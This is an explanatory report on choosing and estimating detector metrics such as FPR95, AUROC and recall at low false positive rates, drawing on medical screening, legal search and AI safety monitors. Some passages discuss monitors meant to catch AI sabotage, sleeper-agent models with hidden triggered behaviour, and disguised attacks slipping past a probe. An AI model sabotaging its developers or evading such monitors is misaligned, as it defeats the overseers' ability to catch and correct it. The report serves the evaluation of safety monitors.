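A gives positives moderately high scores. Few score very low, so a fairly high threshold catches 95% of them, but few score above a threshold that flags only 1% of negatives. B gives most positives high scores, but a minority score about the same as many negatives, so catching 95% requires a threshold low enough to flag those negatives too. A detector of harmful requests might resemble B if most attackers write plainly and a few disguise what they want.

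A's FPR95 is less than half of B's, but B's recall at an FPR of 1% is more than four times A's. Swapping the positive and negative classes swaps the two FPR95 values, because A's negatives are twice as spread out as its positives and B's positives are twice as spread out as its negatives. A paper that doesn't state which class it treats as positive could therefore lead a reader to choose the wrong detector.

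In an extreme case from Liang and colleagues' results, the older method had an AUROC of 0.843 at telling ordinary photographs from random noise for one network, but an FPR95 of 99.2%, which is worse than chance. The noise images probably all had nearly the same score, since one image of random noise looks much like another to a network. If every negative has the same score, AUROC is the share of positives above that score. When this share is below 95%, the threshold has to go below the negatives to reach 95% recall, so the detector flags them all, whereas it flags none when the share is above 95%. On the same images, ODIN raised the AUROC to 0.985 and lowered FPR95 to 1.0%.

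An AUROC of about 0.95 is compatible with almost any FPR95. Suppose 95 out of 100 positives score above every negative and the other five score below every negative. Then AUROC is 0.95 and FPR95 is 0%. If one more positive drops to the bottom, AUROC falls only to 0.94, but FPR95 jumps to 100%.

Higher AUROCs leave less room for this. At 95% recall, each flagged negative outranks about 5% of the positives or more. The share of wrongly ranked pairs is therefore at least a twentieth of FPR95, which means that

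FPR95 ≤ 20 × (1 − AUROC).

An AUROC of 0.99 guarantees an FPR95 of at most 20%, and 0.999 guarantees at most 2%.

### The threshold behind the number

FPR95 is measured at the threshold that gives 95% recall on the test set, and finding that threshold requires the test set's labels. Wang and colleagues describe FPR95 as independent of the threshold, like AUROC and AUPRC, but this is true only in the sense that the researcher doesn't have to choose one. A deployed detector needs its threshold before the items arrive, when nobody has labelled them.

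Suppose an operator sets detectors A and B to the thresholds that gave 95% recall in the test, and all the positives later score one point lower. A's recall falls to 36% and B's to 87%. A has the better FPR95, but it loses more recall because more of its positives scored just above the threshold in the test.

The scores of the positive class set the threshold, and conventions differ on which class is positive. If normal items are the positives, the threshold depends only on their scores, which are usually easy to collect in large numbers, and it stays the same whatever anomalies are in the test. DeVries and Taylor tested a network trained on photographs of house numbers against five sets of unfamiliar images, and FPR95 ranged from 0.9% to 14.0%. Because the threshold was the same for every set, the FPR95 for all five together, 4.2%, was the average of the five weighted by size.

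If anomalies are the positives, the threshold that gives 95% recall has to be set again for each new set of anomalies. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues consider this fundamentally out of line with real use. A researcher can give the same model one threshold for house numbers and another for landscapes, but an operator has to choose a single threshold for all inputs.

To show how much this matters, they tested ODIN and a newer detector, SNGP, on networks trained on CIFAR-10. They set one threshold for each detector so that it flagged 5% of the familiar images, and used that threshold for every set of unfamiliar images.

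| Unfamiliar images | ODIN: AUROC | ODIN: missed | SNGP: AUROC | SNGP: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet (varied objects) | 0.991 | 4.3% | 0.974 | 14.1% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.979 | 11.4% | 0.991 | 5.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.899 | 50.9% | 0.991 | 5.0% |

ODIN missed half of the house numbers at this threshold. A threshold tailored to the house numbers to equalize the two error rates would have missed 18.5% of them and flagged 18.5% of the familiar images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also set the threshold using a set of unfamiliar photographs that they left out of the final test. ODIN then missed 17.0% of the house numbers but flagged 19.6% of the familiar images.

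Their second objection applies to AUROC as well as FPR95. Both measures depend on how much the scores of the two classes overlap, not on how far apart they are. If every negative scores 0.49 and every positive scores 0.51, both measures are perfect, but a slight shift in the scores would ruin the detector.

They propose a new measure, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), for scores between 0 and 1. It comes from plotting the FPR and the miss rate against the threshold and averaging the areas under the two curves. The area under the first curve equals the mean score of the negatives, and the area under the second equals one minus the mean score of the positives. So

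AUTC = ½ × [1 − (mean score of positives − mean score of negatives)].

AUTC is 0 if all positives score 1 and all negatives score 0, and 0.5 for a random detector. The detector with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 has an AUTC of 0.49, barely better than random.

AUTC depends on the scale of the scores. Stretching them so that 0.49 becomes 0 and 0.51 becomes 1 would bring AUTC down to 0 without changing any decisions. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that AUTC penalises well-calibrated scores, which should be near 0.5 when the evidence is unclear. In their test on TinyImageNet, SNGP had a better AUTC than ODIN even though it missed three times as many images at an FPR of 5%.

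More convincingly, they also recommend reporting the FPR and miss rate at one threshold, chosen without the test anomalies and kept the same for all of them. DeVries and Taylor chose a threshold by using familiar images that the classifier had got wrong as stand-ins for unfamiliar ones. For their three networks, the average of the two error rates was only 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points higher than with a threshold set on real unfamiliar images. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that act in a simulated environment, includes a detector whose threshold is the highest score on a held-out set of normal data.

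### Whether FPR95 and AUROC pick the same winner

When one detector is much better than the rest, the two measures usually agree. Wang and colleagues compared nine detectors on seven datasets, and their method, TIDE, came first on both measures every time. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that predicts whether a reasoning step is wrong from a graph of how the parts of a language model influence one another during that step. It also came first on both measures on all three of their datasets.

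Agreement is less reliable further down the table. These are three of the detectors that Zhao and colleagues tested on arithmetic problems, with the FPR95 that equal bell curves would predict from each AUROC:

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 | Predicted FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues' method | 0.925 | 37% | 35% |
| Energy | 0.765 | 74% | 73% |
| CoE-C | 0.694 | 63% | 82% |

Energy, which uses the model's raw outputs, is second by AUROC. CoE-C, which tracks how the model's internal state changes from layer to layer, is second by FPR95. CoE-C is worse than Energy at ranking pairs overall but gives fewer of the errors a very low score. Even the best detector would be hard to use at 95% recall, because only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong and its FPR of 37% therefore means about 32 false alarms for every error caught.

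Ding and colleagues' main results cover 16 combinations of a language model and a set of questions. AUROC and FPR95 rank different detectors first in five of them, and two detectors tie on FPR95 in a sixth. In one case, on school maths problems, their own method has a slightly better AUROC than Energy (0.745 against 0.737) but a clearly worse FPR95 (81% against 73%). Many of the FPR95 values in these comparisons are between 80% and 95%, close to chance, so the threshold with the better FPR95 is often still nearly useless.

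Wang and colleagues report a larger conflict between metrics when comparing two good detectors. On one citation network with altered links, TIDE has a higher AUROC than DeGEM (0.952 against 0.920) and a much higher AUPRC (0.89 against 0.70), but DeGEM has the better FPR95 (19% against 23%). TIDE, like detector B, is better at the top of the ranking, while DeGEM, like detector A, is better at finding the last few anomalies.

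On a second network, TIDE's AUROC is only 0.0005 higher than that of a combination of the two methods, and its FPR95 is worse, at 13.0% against 8.4%. TIDE's FPR95 on that network had a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points between training runs, so the difference in FPR95 could easily be due to chance.

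## Whether to fix recall or the false positive rate

Detector A has the lower FPR95 and detector B has the higher recall at a 1% FPR, so the choice between them depends on which rate the operator holds fixed. Medical screening programmes and people who search large document collections often fix recall and compare FPRs, while researchers in computer security tend to fix a low FPR and compare recall.

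### The argument for fixing recall

The case for treating FPR95 as the number that matters in safety work goes like this:

1. Missing a dangerous item costs far more than a false alarm. A missed request for help with a weapon could cost lives, and a false alarm costs a reviewer a few minutes.
2. A safety requirement should therefore set a minimum recall, such as 95%.
3. Detectors that just meet the minimum miss equally many items, so only their FPRs are left to compare.
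4. The FPR multiplied by the number of benign items is the number of people the system blocks by mistake, or the number of harmless cases someone has to review.

If 100 of a million conversations were harmful, A and B would each miss five of them at 95% recall. A would flag about 150,000 benign conversations and B about 350,000, so reviewers using A would have about 200,000 fewer conversations to read for the same number of misses.

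The last two steps are arithmetic. The doubtful step is requiring at least 95% recall because a miss is far worse than a false positive, without specifying how much worse it has to be.

### Fields that set a minimum recall

In tuberculosis screening, for example, someone who screens positive gets a more expensive confirmatory test, which exposes most false alarms, but someone with the disease who screens negative may go untreated. WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025) explains that developers have therefore traditionally focused on sensitivity, or recall. WHO's earlier targets, listed in *Circulating cell-free RNA in blood as a host response biomarker*, were a recall of at least 90% and an FPR of at most 30%.

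The 2025 document has three sets of minimum requirements instead of one:

| Type of test | Minimum recall | Maximum FPR |
|---|---|---|
| The only screening test before diagnosis | 90% | 20% |
| One of two screening tests in a row | 90% | 40% |
| A cheap test for places with little health care | 60% | 2% |

To get these numbers, WHO's modellers first set targets for a whole screening programme. It should find at least 60% of the cases in the population (50% for the cheap test), and about 5% of the people it sends for diagnosis should have the disease. They then fixed either recall or the FPR and solved for the other.

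Suppose 100 out of 10,000 people have tuberculosis. A test that just meets the requirements in the first row refers 2,070 people for confirmatory testing, 90 of whom have the disease. The cheap test refers 258, 60 of whom have it. Finding the extra 30 cases takes about 1,800 more confirmatory tests, or 60 per case. That may well be worthwhile, but if everyone can get the cheap test and only half the population can get the first test, the cheap test finds more cases, 60 against 45.

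WHO also found that no hypothetical test could meet its targets where only one person in 1,000 has the disease. Harmful conversations in the running example are ten times rarer than that.

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they review everything published on a treatment, because they may have to read thousands of abstracts to find a few dozen relevant studies. Kusa, Peikos and colleagues (2024), in *Normalised Precision at Fixed Recall for Evaluating TAR*, report that work on automating this step has typically required 95% recall. The usual measure is "work saved over sampling", the reduction in reading compared with going through the abstracts in random order until the same recall is reached. In this report's notation,

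work saved at 95% recall = (1 − π) × (95% − FPR95).

Kusa, Lipani and colleagues (2023), in *An analysis of work saved over sampling*, showed that rescaling this measure to run from 0 to 1 gives exactly the true negative rate, which at 95% recall is 1 − FPR95. The field had therefore been using a rescaled form of FPR95 for years. *Open Source Software for Efficient and Transparent Reviews* (2020) reports that its program, ASReview, saved 83% of the work on average, which corresponds to an FPR95 of about 12% if relevant papers are rare.

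Lawyers searching a company's files for evidence also put recall first, since the other side often asks for "all" documents on a subject. According to *An Uncommon Task* (2022), the organisers of a long-running series of legal search software tests held that recall should always take priority over precision. But Kusa, Peikos and colleagues give 80% as a common recall target in legal work, well below the target in medicine. Lawyers can't keep searching indefinitely, and courts consider whether the cost of a search is proportionate to the case.

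### When reviewers can't read all the flags

Flagging a harmful conversation helps only if someone reads it. Suppose a team can read 1,000 conversations out of the million and starts with the highest scores. It would find about 61 of the 100 harmful conversations with detector B, but probably one or none with detector A, even though A has the better FPR95. To reach 95% recall with A, the team would have to read 150,000 conversations.

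Defenders of fixed recall have two good replies. One is that a human doesn't have to handle the flags. In Anthropic's system, a stronger classifier examines whatever the probe flags, so a false alarm at the probe uses only some computation. WHO allows an FPR of 40% for a test that comes before another test for much the same reason. However, each further stage loses some positives, so a minimum recall for the first stage doesn't guarantee the same recall for the whole system. In WHO's illustration of two screening tests followed by a diagnostic test, the first screening test catches 90% of cases, 72% are left after the second, and the diagnostic test confirms 60%.

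The other reply is that the company chooses the size of its team. If it needs 95% recall to operate safely and can't review the flags, it could hire more reviewers, build a better detector or withdraw the product. Reporting only the recall that the current team can achieve would hide that problem, while FPR95 shows how large it is. This seems logically right to me, but it assumes someone has established that safety requires 95% recall.

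### Which positives the detector misses

Recall counts every positive equally. If 95 of 100 harmful conversations come from amateurs and five from experts, a detector can reach 95% recall while missing every conversation from an expert. This is plausible, since the Gemini probe missed disguised attacks about five times as often as plain ones. Attackers also learn which disguises work and use them more.

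*Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation* (2023) raises the same problem for literature searches and proposes judging a search by how much each missed study would have changed the review's result. That change could range from almost nothing for a small study to a reversed conclusion for a large trial.

Recall at a 1% FPR is also an average over the positives, so fixing the FPR doesn't help here. It is better to set a separate minimum recall for the most dangerous kinds of item, or to give them more weight. Both require enough examples of each kind.

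### Where the positives come from

Setting a threshold at 95% recall requires positives that resemble the ones the detector will be used to find. Real examples of some behaviors, such as an AI system sabotaging its developers' work, are scarce, so researchers often have to produce artificial ones, for example by instructing a model to deceive. A threshold that catches 95% of the artificial examples may catch far fewer real ones, and researchers would have too few real examples to notice.

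Setting a threshold for a 1% FPR takes only benign data, which a company has in abundance. It can even use random traffic without labelling it. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the harmful ones can change the share flagged by at most 0.01 percentage points. (This shortcut fails when the target FPR is itself about 0.01%.)

Checking recall can require a lot of document review, even when positives are fairly common. For legal search, Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) note in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* that estimating recall to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 relevant documents. If 1% of the collection is relevant, a random sample would need about 38,500 documents to include that many. If one in 10,000 is relevant, it would need nearly four million.

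Experts may also disagree about what counts as a positive. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) estimates that if one expert read an entire collection of legal documents and a second expert judged the result, the first would score about 65% on both recall and precision. A 95% recall target means little when the labels are that uncertain. People may disagree just as much about whether a chatbot's answer was deceptive.

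Another difficulty is that measuring recall requires looking for positives among the items the detector did not flag. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, community health workers sent people for a laboratory tuberculosis test if their risk score was at least 4. *Data-driven identification of communities with high levels of tuberculosis infection* reports 100% recall at that threshold, but people who scored below 4 were not normally sent for the test, so any cases among them would probably have stayed unknown.

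Misses are no less important when the false positive rate is fixed. Measuring recall at a 1% FPR also requires positive examples, and the figure will be wrong if they are unrepresentative. But an operator who promises to flag 1% of benign conversations can easily check that every day, while a promise to catch 95% of harmful ones may be impossible to check.

### When false alarms do harm

The argument for fixed recall assumes that a false alarm takes only a few minutes of a reviewer's time. But the harm can be much greater if a text detector's false alarm leads to a student being accused of cheating. In medicine, giving up specificity to miss fewer cases leads to more overdiagnosis, as *A Roadmap for the Rational Use of Biomarkers in Oral Disease Screening* points out. False alarms can also reduce recall in practice if reviewers stop taking alarms seriously, as Axelsson feared.

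The operator can often reduce this harm without moving the threshold. After a flag, a system could run a second check instead of blocking the user, and a teacher could ask for a student's drafts instead of opening a disciplinary case. The same detector might then reasonably run at 95% recall for one purpose and at an FPR of 0.01% for another.

### Why 95%?

The 95% target is arbitrary. Some reviewers of medical research insist on 100%, and the WHO accepts 60% for one kind of test. *Can AI be Easy?* (2026) describes a quick way to find relevant papers and reports that the method's recall levelled off near 82% on one collection. It recommends aiming for higher recall in regulatory submissions and medical reviews, where missing a paper is worse than reading an irrelevant one.

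The choice has a large effect because the ROC curve is usually flat near the top, where each extra point of recall adds many false alarms. If the scores of positives and negatives follow bell curves of equal width and the AUROC is 0.99, the FPR is 2% at 90% recall, 5% at 95% and 17% at 99%. In the Congo study, raising the threshold from 4 to 6 would have lowered recall from 100% to 98% and the FPR from 54% to 33%. The higher threshold would have avoided 2,692 laboratory tests, 36% of the total, and missed one case.

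The convention of 95% recall still makes papers easier to compare, and an FPR of 1% would be no less arbitrary. For requirements in real use, however, *Assessment of the required performance*, on tests for intestinal worms, warns against stating separate minimums for sensitivity and specificity. Its lowest acceptable values are 60% sensitivity and 94% specificity, but a test that only just reached both could lead health programmes to bad decisions. It recommends listing acceptable pairs of values instead.

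### The case for fixing a low false positive rate

The best-known argument for fixing the false positive rate comes from Carlini and colleagues, who study privacy attacks in which the attacker uses the detector. An attacker who can say with near certainty that a few particular patients were in a medical dataset has violated their privacy, even if the attack fails on everyone else. Missing the others matters little to the attacker, but false positives make the attack's answers untrustworthy.

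Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks that try to tell whether a person was in a model's training data. One is always right about 0.1% of people and guesses at random about the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have the same overall accuracy, but the first is a serious privacy breach and the second is practically useless. The two differ in their recall at a very low false positive rate (FPR), so Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting recall at FPRs such as 0.1% or 0.001%, along with the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes. They prefer this to precision because precision depends on the share of people who were in the training data, which is often unknown. Some earlier papers reported results that amounted to FPRs between 3% and 40%, which they consider too high to mean much in practice.

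Other researchers adopted their advice. *LeakBoost* (2026), which presents a newer attack of this kind, calls it the convention and includes AUROC only for comparison with older work.

Rozenshteyn brought the idea to AI alignment in *PSA*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Rozenshteyn asked anyone presenting a detector of misaligned behaviour to report recall at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and to plot the ROC curve with both axes logarithmic. An Anthropic post about detecting "sleeper agents", models with hidden bad behaviour that a trigger sets off, prompted the request. Nearly all the detectors in the Anthropic post had AUROCs of about 0.99, which made them hard to tell apart. Rozenshteyn's main reason for borrowing the standard is that rare events matter a great deal in both fields.

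That reason is incomplete, because a privacy attacker can ignore misses but someone guarding against a dangerous model cannot. A monitor that confidently catches one sabotage attempt in 1,000 and misses the rest would be a poor safeguard, although a privacy attack with the same recall and confidence would be a serious breach.

The case for fixing a low false positive rate is stronger when the same model misbehaves repeatedly. All copies of a model share the same weights, so one confirmed case of sabotage is a reason to investigate every copy. If a monitor has a 20% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, it has an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts. Low recall may then be tolerable, provided that reviewers believe the alarm. But repetition doesn't help if the first attempt is catastrophic, or if the model uses the same trick each time and the monitor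 can't detect it.

### Partial AUROC

Someone who knows roughly which FPRs are acceptable, but not the exact one, can average recall over that range. For FPRs from 0 to a limit α, the partial AUROC is

(1/α) × ∫ TPR(f) df, with f running from 0 to α.

Some papers define the partial AUROC as the area under the ROC curve up to an FPR of α, while others multiply that area by 1/α. In Flach's list, recall is 40% over the first tenth of the FPR axis and 60% over the second, so the partial AUROC up to an FPR of 20% is 0.50 with the factor 1/α, compared with 0.80 for the whole curve.

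*LeakBoost* reports a partial area under the ROC curve alongside recall at a fixed low FPR, on the grounds that the area is more stable. A few negatives with unusually high scores can change recall at one FPR a lot, but they have less effect on recall averaged over many FPRs.

People who want to fix recall can likewise restrict the area to the top of the plot, where recall is, say, at least 80%. In Flach's list, the ninth positive comes at an FPR of 50% and the tenth at 70%, so the average FPR over that range is 60%. Another option is to limit both rates at once and measure only the area inside the resulting rectangle.

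When two ROC curves cross, changing the range over which the partial area is measured can reverse which detector scores higher. A partial area is useful to researchers comparing methods before anyone has decided how to use them. For an operator with a known threshold, the recall and false positive rate at that threshold are more useful.

### The least-cost threshold

If we can put a cost on each kind of error, there is no need to fix either rate by convention. Let c_FN be the cost of a miss and c_FP the cost of a false alarm. In these terms, Hand's average loss per item is

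π × c_FN × (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) × c_FP × FPR.

Lowering the threshold slightly adds (1 − π) × c_FP for each unit of FPR and saves π × c_FN for each unit of recall. It is worth doing as long as the saving is larger, which means as long as the ROC curve is steeper than a certain value. For a curve without dents, the least-cost point is where

slope = (1 − π) × c_FP / (π × c_FN).

Rare positives make this slope steep and move the best point towards the bottom left of the plot, where FPRs are low. Misses that are much worse than false alarms make it shallow and move the point towards the top right. When positives are rare, a high-recall point is therefore best only if misses are worse than false alarms by enough to offset that rarity.

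Take a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 and bell curves of equal width. The means are then d = 3.29 standard deviations apart. With the negatives centred on zero, the slope at threshold t is exp(dt − d²/2), and setting this equal to the required slope m gives

t = d/2 + ln(m)/d.

If the base rate is 1 in 10,000 and a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the required slope is almost exactly 1. Its logarithm is about zero, so the best threshold is halfway between the two means, where recall is 95% and the FPR is 5%. The table gives the best point for other relative weights of misses and false alarms, with the errors per million conversations.

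| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best recall | Best FPR | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 0.1% | 40 | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 83% | 1% | 17 | 9,500 |
| 10,000 | 95% | 5% | 5 | 50,000 |
| 100,000 | 99% | 17% | 1 | 172,000 |

The wrong threshold can do a lot of harm. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the total harm equals about 5,200 false alarms at the best threshold, 10,000 if the detector flags nothing, and 50,500 at 95% recall. The company would do better to switch the detector off than to insist on 95% recall. If a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, 95% recall is the best choice, and the threshold with 60% recall does four times as much harm.

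Nobody knows exactly how to weigh these errors, but the thresholds people choose suggest how they weigh them. A company willing to read up to 106 conversations to find a harmful one is close to the first row. In the Congo study, keeping the threshold at 4 instead of 6 meant 2,692 extra laboratory tests for one extra case. Yang and colleagues describe rules for legal searches that stop when finding the next relevant document would mean reading too many others, which they connect to the legal principle of proportionality. Each of these decisions depends on how much extra checking the next catch requires. The average over all catches so far can be much lower. At the best point in the first row, there are only about 20 false alarms per harmful conversation caught, but the last few catches added about 100 each.

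Fixing either rate also implies that some number of false alarms is as bad as one miss, and that number changes with the detector. The next table shows what the number would have to be for each rule to give the best threshold, again with equal bell curves and a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

| AUROC | Recall fixed at 95% | FPR fixed at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 38,000 | 760 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 1,100 |
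| 0.999 | 940 | 5,400 |

Hand found much the same flaw in AUROC. Someone who demands 95% recall from every detector acts as if a miss were 40 times worse with a poor detector than with an excellent one. Fixing the FPR instead errs the other way, which means accepting too little recall from a poor detector or too many false alarms from a good one, depending on how bad a miss really is relative to a false alarm.

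The calculation assumes that each additional error of a given kind costs the same as the first. This is reasonable for false alarms, which cost reviewers' wages, until no more reviewers are available. It is less reasonable for misses that lead to disasters, and a regulator may refuse to put a price on those and set a minimum recall instead.

### What decides which rate to fix

Whether to fix recall or the false positive rate depends on which limit the operator can't change, and that often depends on what happens after a flag. For example, when a thyroid lump looks neither clearly benign nor clearly cancerous under the microscope, doctors may use a genetic test to rule cancer out, so that the patient can avoid surgery, or to rule it in. For lumps with a 20% to 40% chance of being cancer, *Genetic testing for indeterminate thyroid cytology* recommends a sensitivity (recall) of at least 90%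 for ruling out and a specificity of at least 80% (a false positive rate of at most 20%) for ruling in.

When a probe screens all of a chatbot's traffic, nothing else checks the conversations it passes, so any positives it misses go undetected. If each flag gets an inexpensive second check, it makes sense to set a minimum recall and compare probes by their false positive rate at that recall. The minimum should be whatever the whole system needs, which may be 99% or 80% rather than 95%. Recall should also be measured on realistic positives.

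The last stage before a person reads the conversation, or before the company suspends an account, rules conversations in. The number of reviewers, or the number of innocent users the company is prepared to punish, limits this stage's FPR. A team that can read 1,000 conversations in a million should compare detectors by recall at an FPR of about 0.1%, even if a miss would be terrible, because it can't act on any more flags. If that recall is too low to be safe, changing the threshold won't fix it.

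## How many examples each number needs

A test set is a sample, and another sample of the same size would give somewhat different numbers, by an amount that depends on the measure. A hundred positives and a hundred negatives are enough for a fairly good estimate of AUROC, but they are nearly useless for estimating recall at an FPR of 0.1%, because that threshold depends on the highest-scoring one in 1,000 negatives.

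### The standard error of AUROC

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. In about 95% of samples the true value lies within two standard errors of the estimate, and this range is called the 95% confidence interval. For an AUROC of A, measured on P positives and N negatives without ties, Hanley and McNeil give

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (P × N).

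Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both outrank one random negative, and Q₂ is the chance that one random positive outranks two random negatives. In the paper's example of 109 CT images, A is 0.893, Q₁ is 0.818 and Q₂ is 0.831, so the standard error of A is 0.032. The 95% interval for A runs from about 0.83 to 0.96.

If the 2,958 pairs of images were independent, only the first term would matter and the standard error would be 0.006. The actual standard error is more than five times as large because each image belongs to dozens of pairs, so a single normal image that looks abnormal causes errors in many pairs.

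Quadrupling both groups halves the standard error, but enlarging only one group soon stops helping much. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026) notes that with P positive and N negative examples, the variance (the square of the standard error) is roughly proportional to 1/P + 1/N. With 100 harmful conversations, going from 100 benign ones to a million would only halve the variance, cutting the standard error by about 30%.

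### Comparing two detectors on the same items

Suppose two detectors have true AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.90. Hanley and McNeil calculated that a study must test each detector on 176 positives and 176 negatives to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. This assumes that the detectors are tested on separate sets of items. Testing both on the same items usually takes fewer, because an unusually hard sample lowers both AUROCs and so has less effect on the difference between them.

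The standard way to account for this is a test from DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*. It uses

SE(A₁ − A₂)² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × covariance.

To estimate the covariance, the test calculates, for each detector, the share of negatives that each positive outranks and the share of positives that outrank each negative. If the same items are hard for both detectors, these shares rise and fall together and the covariance is large. Suppose each AUROC has a standard error of 0.014 and the two differ by 0.02. If the detectors were tested on separate items, the difference has a standard error of 0.020 and could easily be chance. If they were tested on the same items and the two estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error is 0.009 and the difference is significant.

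DeLong's test can't handle partial areas. For these, the widely used software package *pROC* (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2011) offers the bootstrap. It draws a new sample of the same size from the test items, with replacement, recalculates both curves, and repeats this 2,000 times or more. The spread of the results gives the standard error. The same method works for recall at a fixed FPR.

One example compares a blood protein with a neurological score as predictors of a poor outcome in 141 patients with bleeding around the brain. At FPRs up to 10%, the partial areas under the two ROC curves were almost the same, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.8). At recalls above 90%, the neurological score was clearly better (p = 0.005). But the score's recall at an FPR of 10% had a 95% interval from 33% to 69%, so it might catch only a third of the patients at risk or as many as two-thirds.

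DeLong's test also treats the scores as given. Hsu and Lieli (2021), in *Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices*, warn that the test can mislead when researchers compare two models, one of which contains the other, on the same data they used to fit them. Testing on separate data makes the usual methods valid again, but leaves less data for both fitting and testing.

### Recall and FPR at a fixed threshold

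If someone chose the threshold before seeing the test data, recall is a proportion, like the share of heads in coin tosses. The binomial distribution then gives an exact 95% confidence interval for the true recall. For a detector that catches 95 of 100 positives, the interval runs from 88.7% to 98.4%. If the true recall were 88.7%, the detector would catch 95 or more only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 98.4%, it would catch 95 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

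| Positives caught | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 75% to 99.9% |
| 95 of 100 | 89% to 98% |
| 950 of 1,000 | 93.5% to 96.3% |

A recall interval from 88.7% to 98.4% means that the detector could miss anywhere from 1.6% to 11.3% of positives, a sevenfold range. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), which covers programs that scan records of AI agents' work for problems, calculates that 100 positives are enough to measure a recall of about 85% to within 8.5 percentage points.

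The FPR has the same kind of interval, but it depends on the number of negatives, which are usually easier to collect. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* evaluated screening for opioid misuse with 226 positives and 1,711 negatives. The standard error was about 3 percentage points for recall but less than 1 point for specificity, which is 1 − FPR. The two best models had recalls of 51% and 48%, and their intervals overlapped heavily.

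A detector with no false alarms in a test may still have an FPR above zero. If the true FPR is p, the chance of no false alarms among n independent negatives is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, known as the rule of three, since −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Showing that an FPR is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 negatives with no false alarms, or about 4,700 with one.

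This limit is one-sided, so the whole 5% goes to the risk that the FPR is above the limit. A two-sided interval allows 2.5% on each side and reaches about 3.7/n. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), one detector has no false alarms on 75 safe cases. Its two-sided interval reaches 4.8%, whereas the one-sided limit is 3.9%.

### Why FPR95 has error from both groups

FPR95 is harder to estimate because its threshold also comes from the data. The negatives are a sample, so the share of them above any threshold is uncertain. The positives are a sample too, so the threshold that catches 95% of them in the test might catch 92% or 97% of all positives. Each error in recall then becomes an error in the FPR, and the steepness of the ROC curve determines how large it is. In large samples, the variance of FPR95 is approximately

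FPR95 × (1 − FPR95) / N + (0.95 × 0.05 / P) / slope²,

where the slope is that of the ROC curve at 95% recall. Koopmeiners and Feng (2011), in *Asymptotic properties of the sequential empirical ROC, PPV and NPV curves*, derive the matching formula for recall at a fixed FPR f:

TPR × (1 − TPR) / P + slope² × f × (1 − f) / N.

The formula for the error in FPR at a fixed recall is nearly identical to the one for recall at a fixed FPR, except that the slope of the ROC curve divides in the first and multiplies in the second. A flat curve therefore makes FPR95 less precise, and a steep one makes recall at a low FPR less precise. ROC curves tend to be flat near 95% recall and steep near an FPR of 1%, so both problems are common.

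Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 and its scores for positives and negatives follow bell curves of equal width. The slope of its ROC curve is about a third at 95% recall, so an error of 1 percentage point in recall becomes an error of 3 points in the FPR. At an FPR of 1% the slope is 15, and an error of 1 point in the FPR becomes 15 points in recall. The table gives the standard errors for three sizes of test set.

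| Measure | True value | 100 positives, 100 negatives | 100 positives, 10,000 negatives | 1,000 positives, 10,000 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| FPR95 | 25% | 8 points | 7 points | 2 points |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 50% | 16 points | 5 points | 2 points |

With 100 positives and 100 negatives, the standard error of recall at a 1% FPR is more than ten times that of AUROC. Every example affects AUROC, but only the one or two highest-scoring negatives determine the threshold for a 1% FPR. Adding negatives solves most of that problem. It hardly helps the false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95), because the FPR95 threshold still depends on the five or so lowest-scoring of the 100 positives.

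Part of the gap between AUROC and the other two comes from their different scales. If this detector's AUROC were 0.936 instead of 0.964, its FPR95 would be 31% instead of 18%. That difference in AUROC is only two standard errors with 100 positives and 100 negatives.

The formulas are also least reliable at extreme FPRs, where few scores are available to estimate the slope. Li and Yu (*Design-based causal inference for ROC curves*, 2026) used ROC curves to compare treated and untreated groups in experiments, and needed a separate method for the extreme tail.

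Robin and colleagues point out the related mistake of choosing a threshold from the data and then calculating separate intervals for recall and the FPR as if the threshold had been fixed in advance. Resampling avoids this mistake only if the program chooses the threshold again in every new sample.

### A threshold with a guarantee

An operator usually wants to know whether the threshold in use meets the FPR limit. Picking the threshold that flags 5% of the benign examples in a dataset doesn't ensure that the true FPR is at most 5%. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets and set the threshold this way in each. The true FPR was above 5% in about half of them. Choosing the threshold by cross-validation, which averages the error over several parts of the data, did no better.

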